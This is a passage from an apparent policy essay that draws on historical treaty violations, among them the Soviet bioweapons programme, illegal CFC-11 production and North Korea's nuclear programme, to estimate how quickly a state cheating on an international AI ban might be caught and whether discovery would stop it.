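All four fall short, and so would the Soviet case if the Sverdlovsk accident counted as discovery, since a four-year delay gives 22%. These are very rough estimates, because each infers an average from a single delay. The bans also had little inspection, and the biological and naval treaties had none. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments reported their own production. In North Korea, inspectors found cheating within months of being allowed in. An AI ban with inspectors, chip records and protected informants should catch cheats sooner, but the figures suggest that a ban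 without them would leave a cheat plenty of time.

The results of discovery varied even more than the delay before it. Illegal CFC-11 production fell within about a year, after a government acted against private firms that were saving a few million dollars. North Korea kept its nuclear programme, and the *Gorizia* stayed in service. States were less willing to comply when they had more at stake, which suggests that discovery may not end violations of an AI ban, since AI might give a state a decisive lead.

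### What the historical record leaves out

Any list of known violations leaves out the best-hidden ones, so it probably makes discovery look faster than it is. If discovery took 14 years on average, as it did in the Soviet case, about a quarter of secret programmes would still be undiscovered after 20 years.

Several of these secrets also came out because a government fell or changed. The Allies learned the full details of the *Yamato* after defeating Japan, Yeltsin admitted to the biological weapons after the Soviet Union broke up, and de Klerk disclosed the bombs while negotiating an end to white rule. A government that gained a decisive lead by cheating would be unlikely to lose power, so historians would be least likely to learn about the successes that matter most for an AI ban.

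It is harder to establish why a state or firm broke a ban than to establish that it did. The Soviet military's papers on the decision remain classified, and the scientists who talked to Leitenberg and Zilinskas did not have the clearance to know why their leaders had made it. Soviet defectors may exaggerate to please their hosts, and officials who stayed have reason to say that they were only responding to a threat. The foam companies' explanations reached the public through campaigners who wanted stricter enforcement. Governments that considered cheating and decided against it leave even less evidence, so nobody can count how often the fear of discovery deterred them.

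In none of these cases could one party have gained a permanent advantage over the others. The nearest historical parallel is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, which broke no ban. The United States did not use this monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. But it had only a handful of bombs at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response. If only one state had superintelligence, it might face no such obstacle and might show less restraint.
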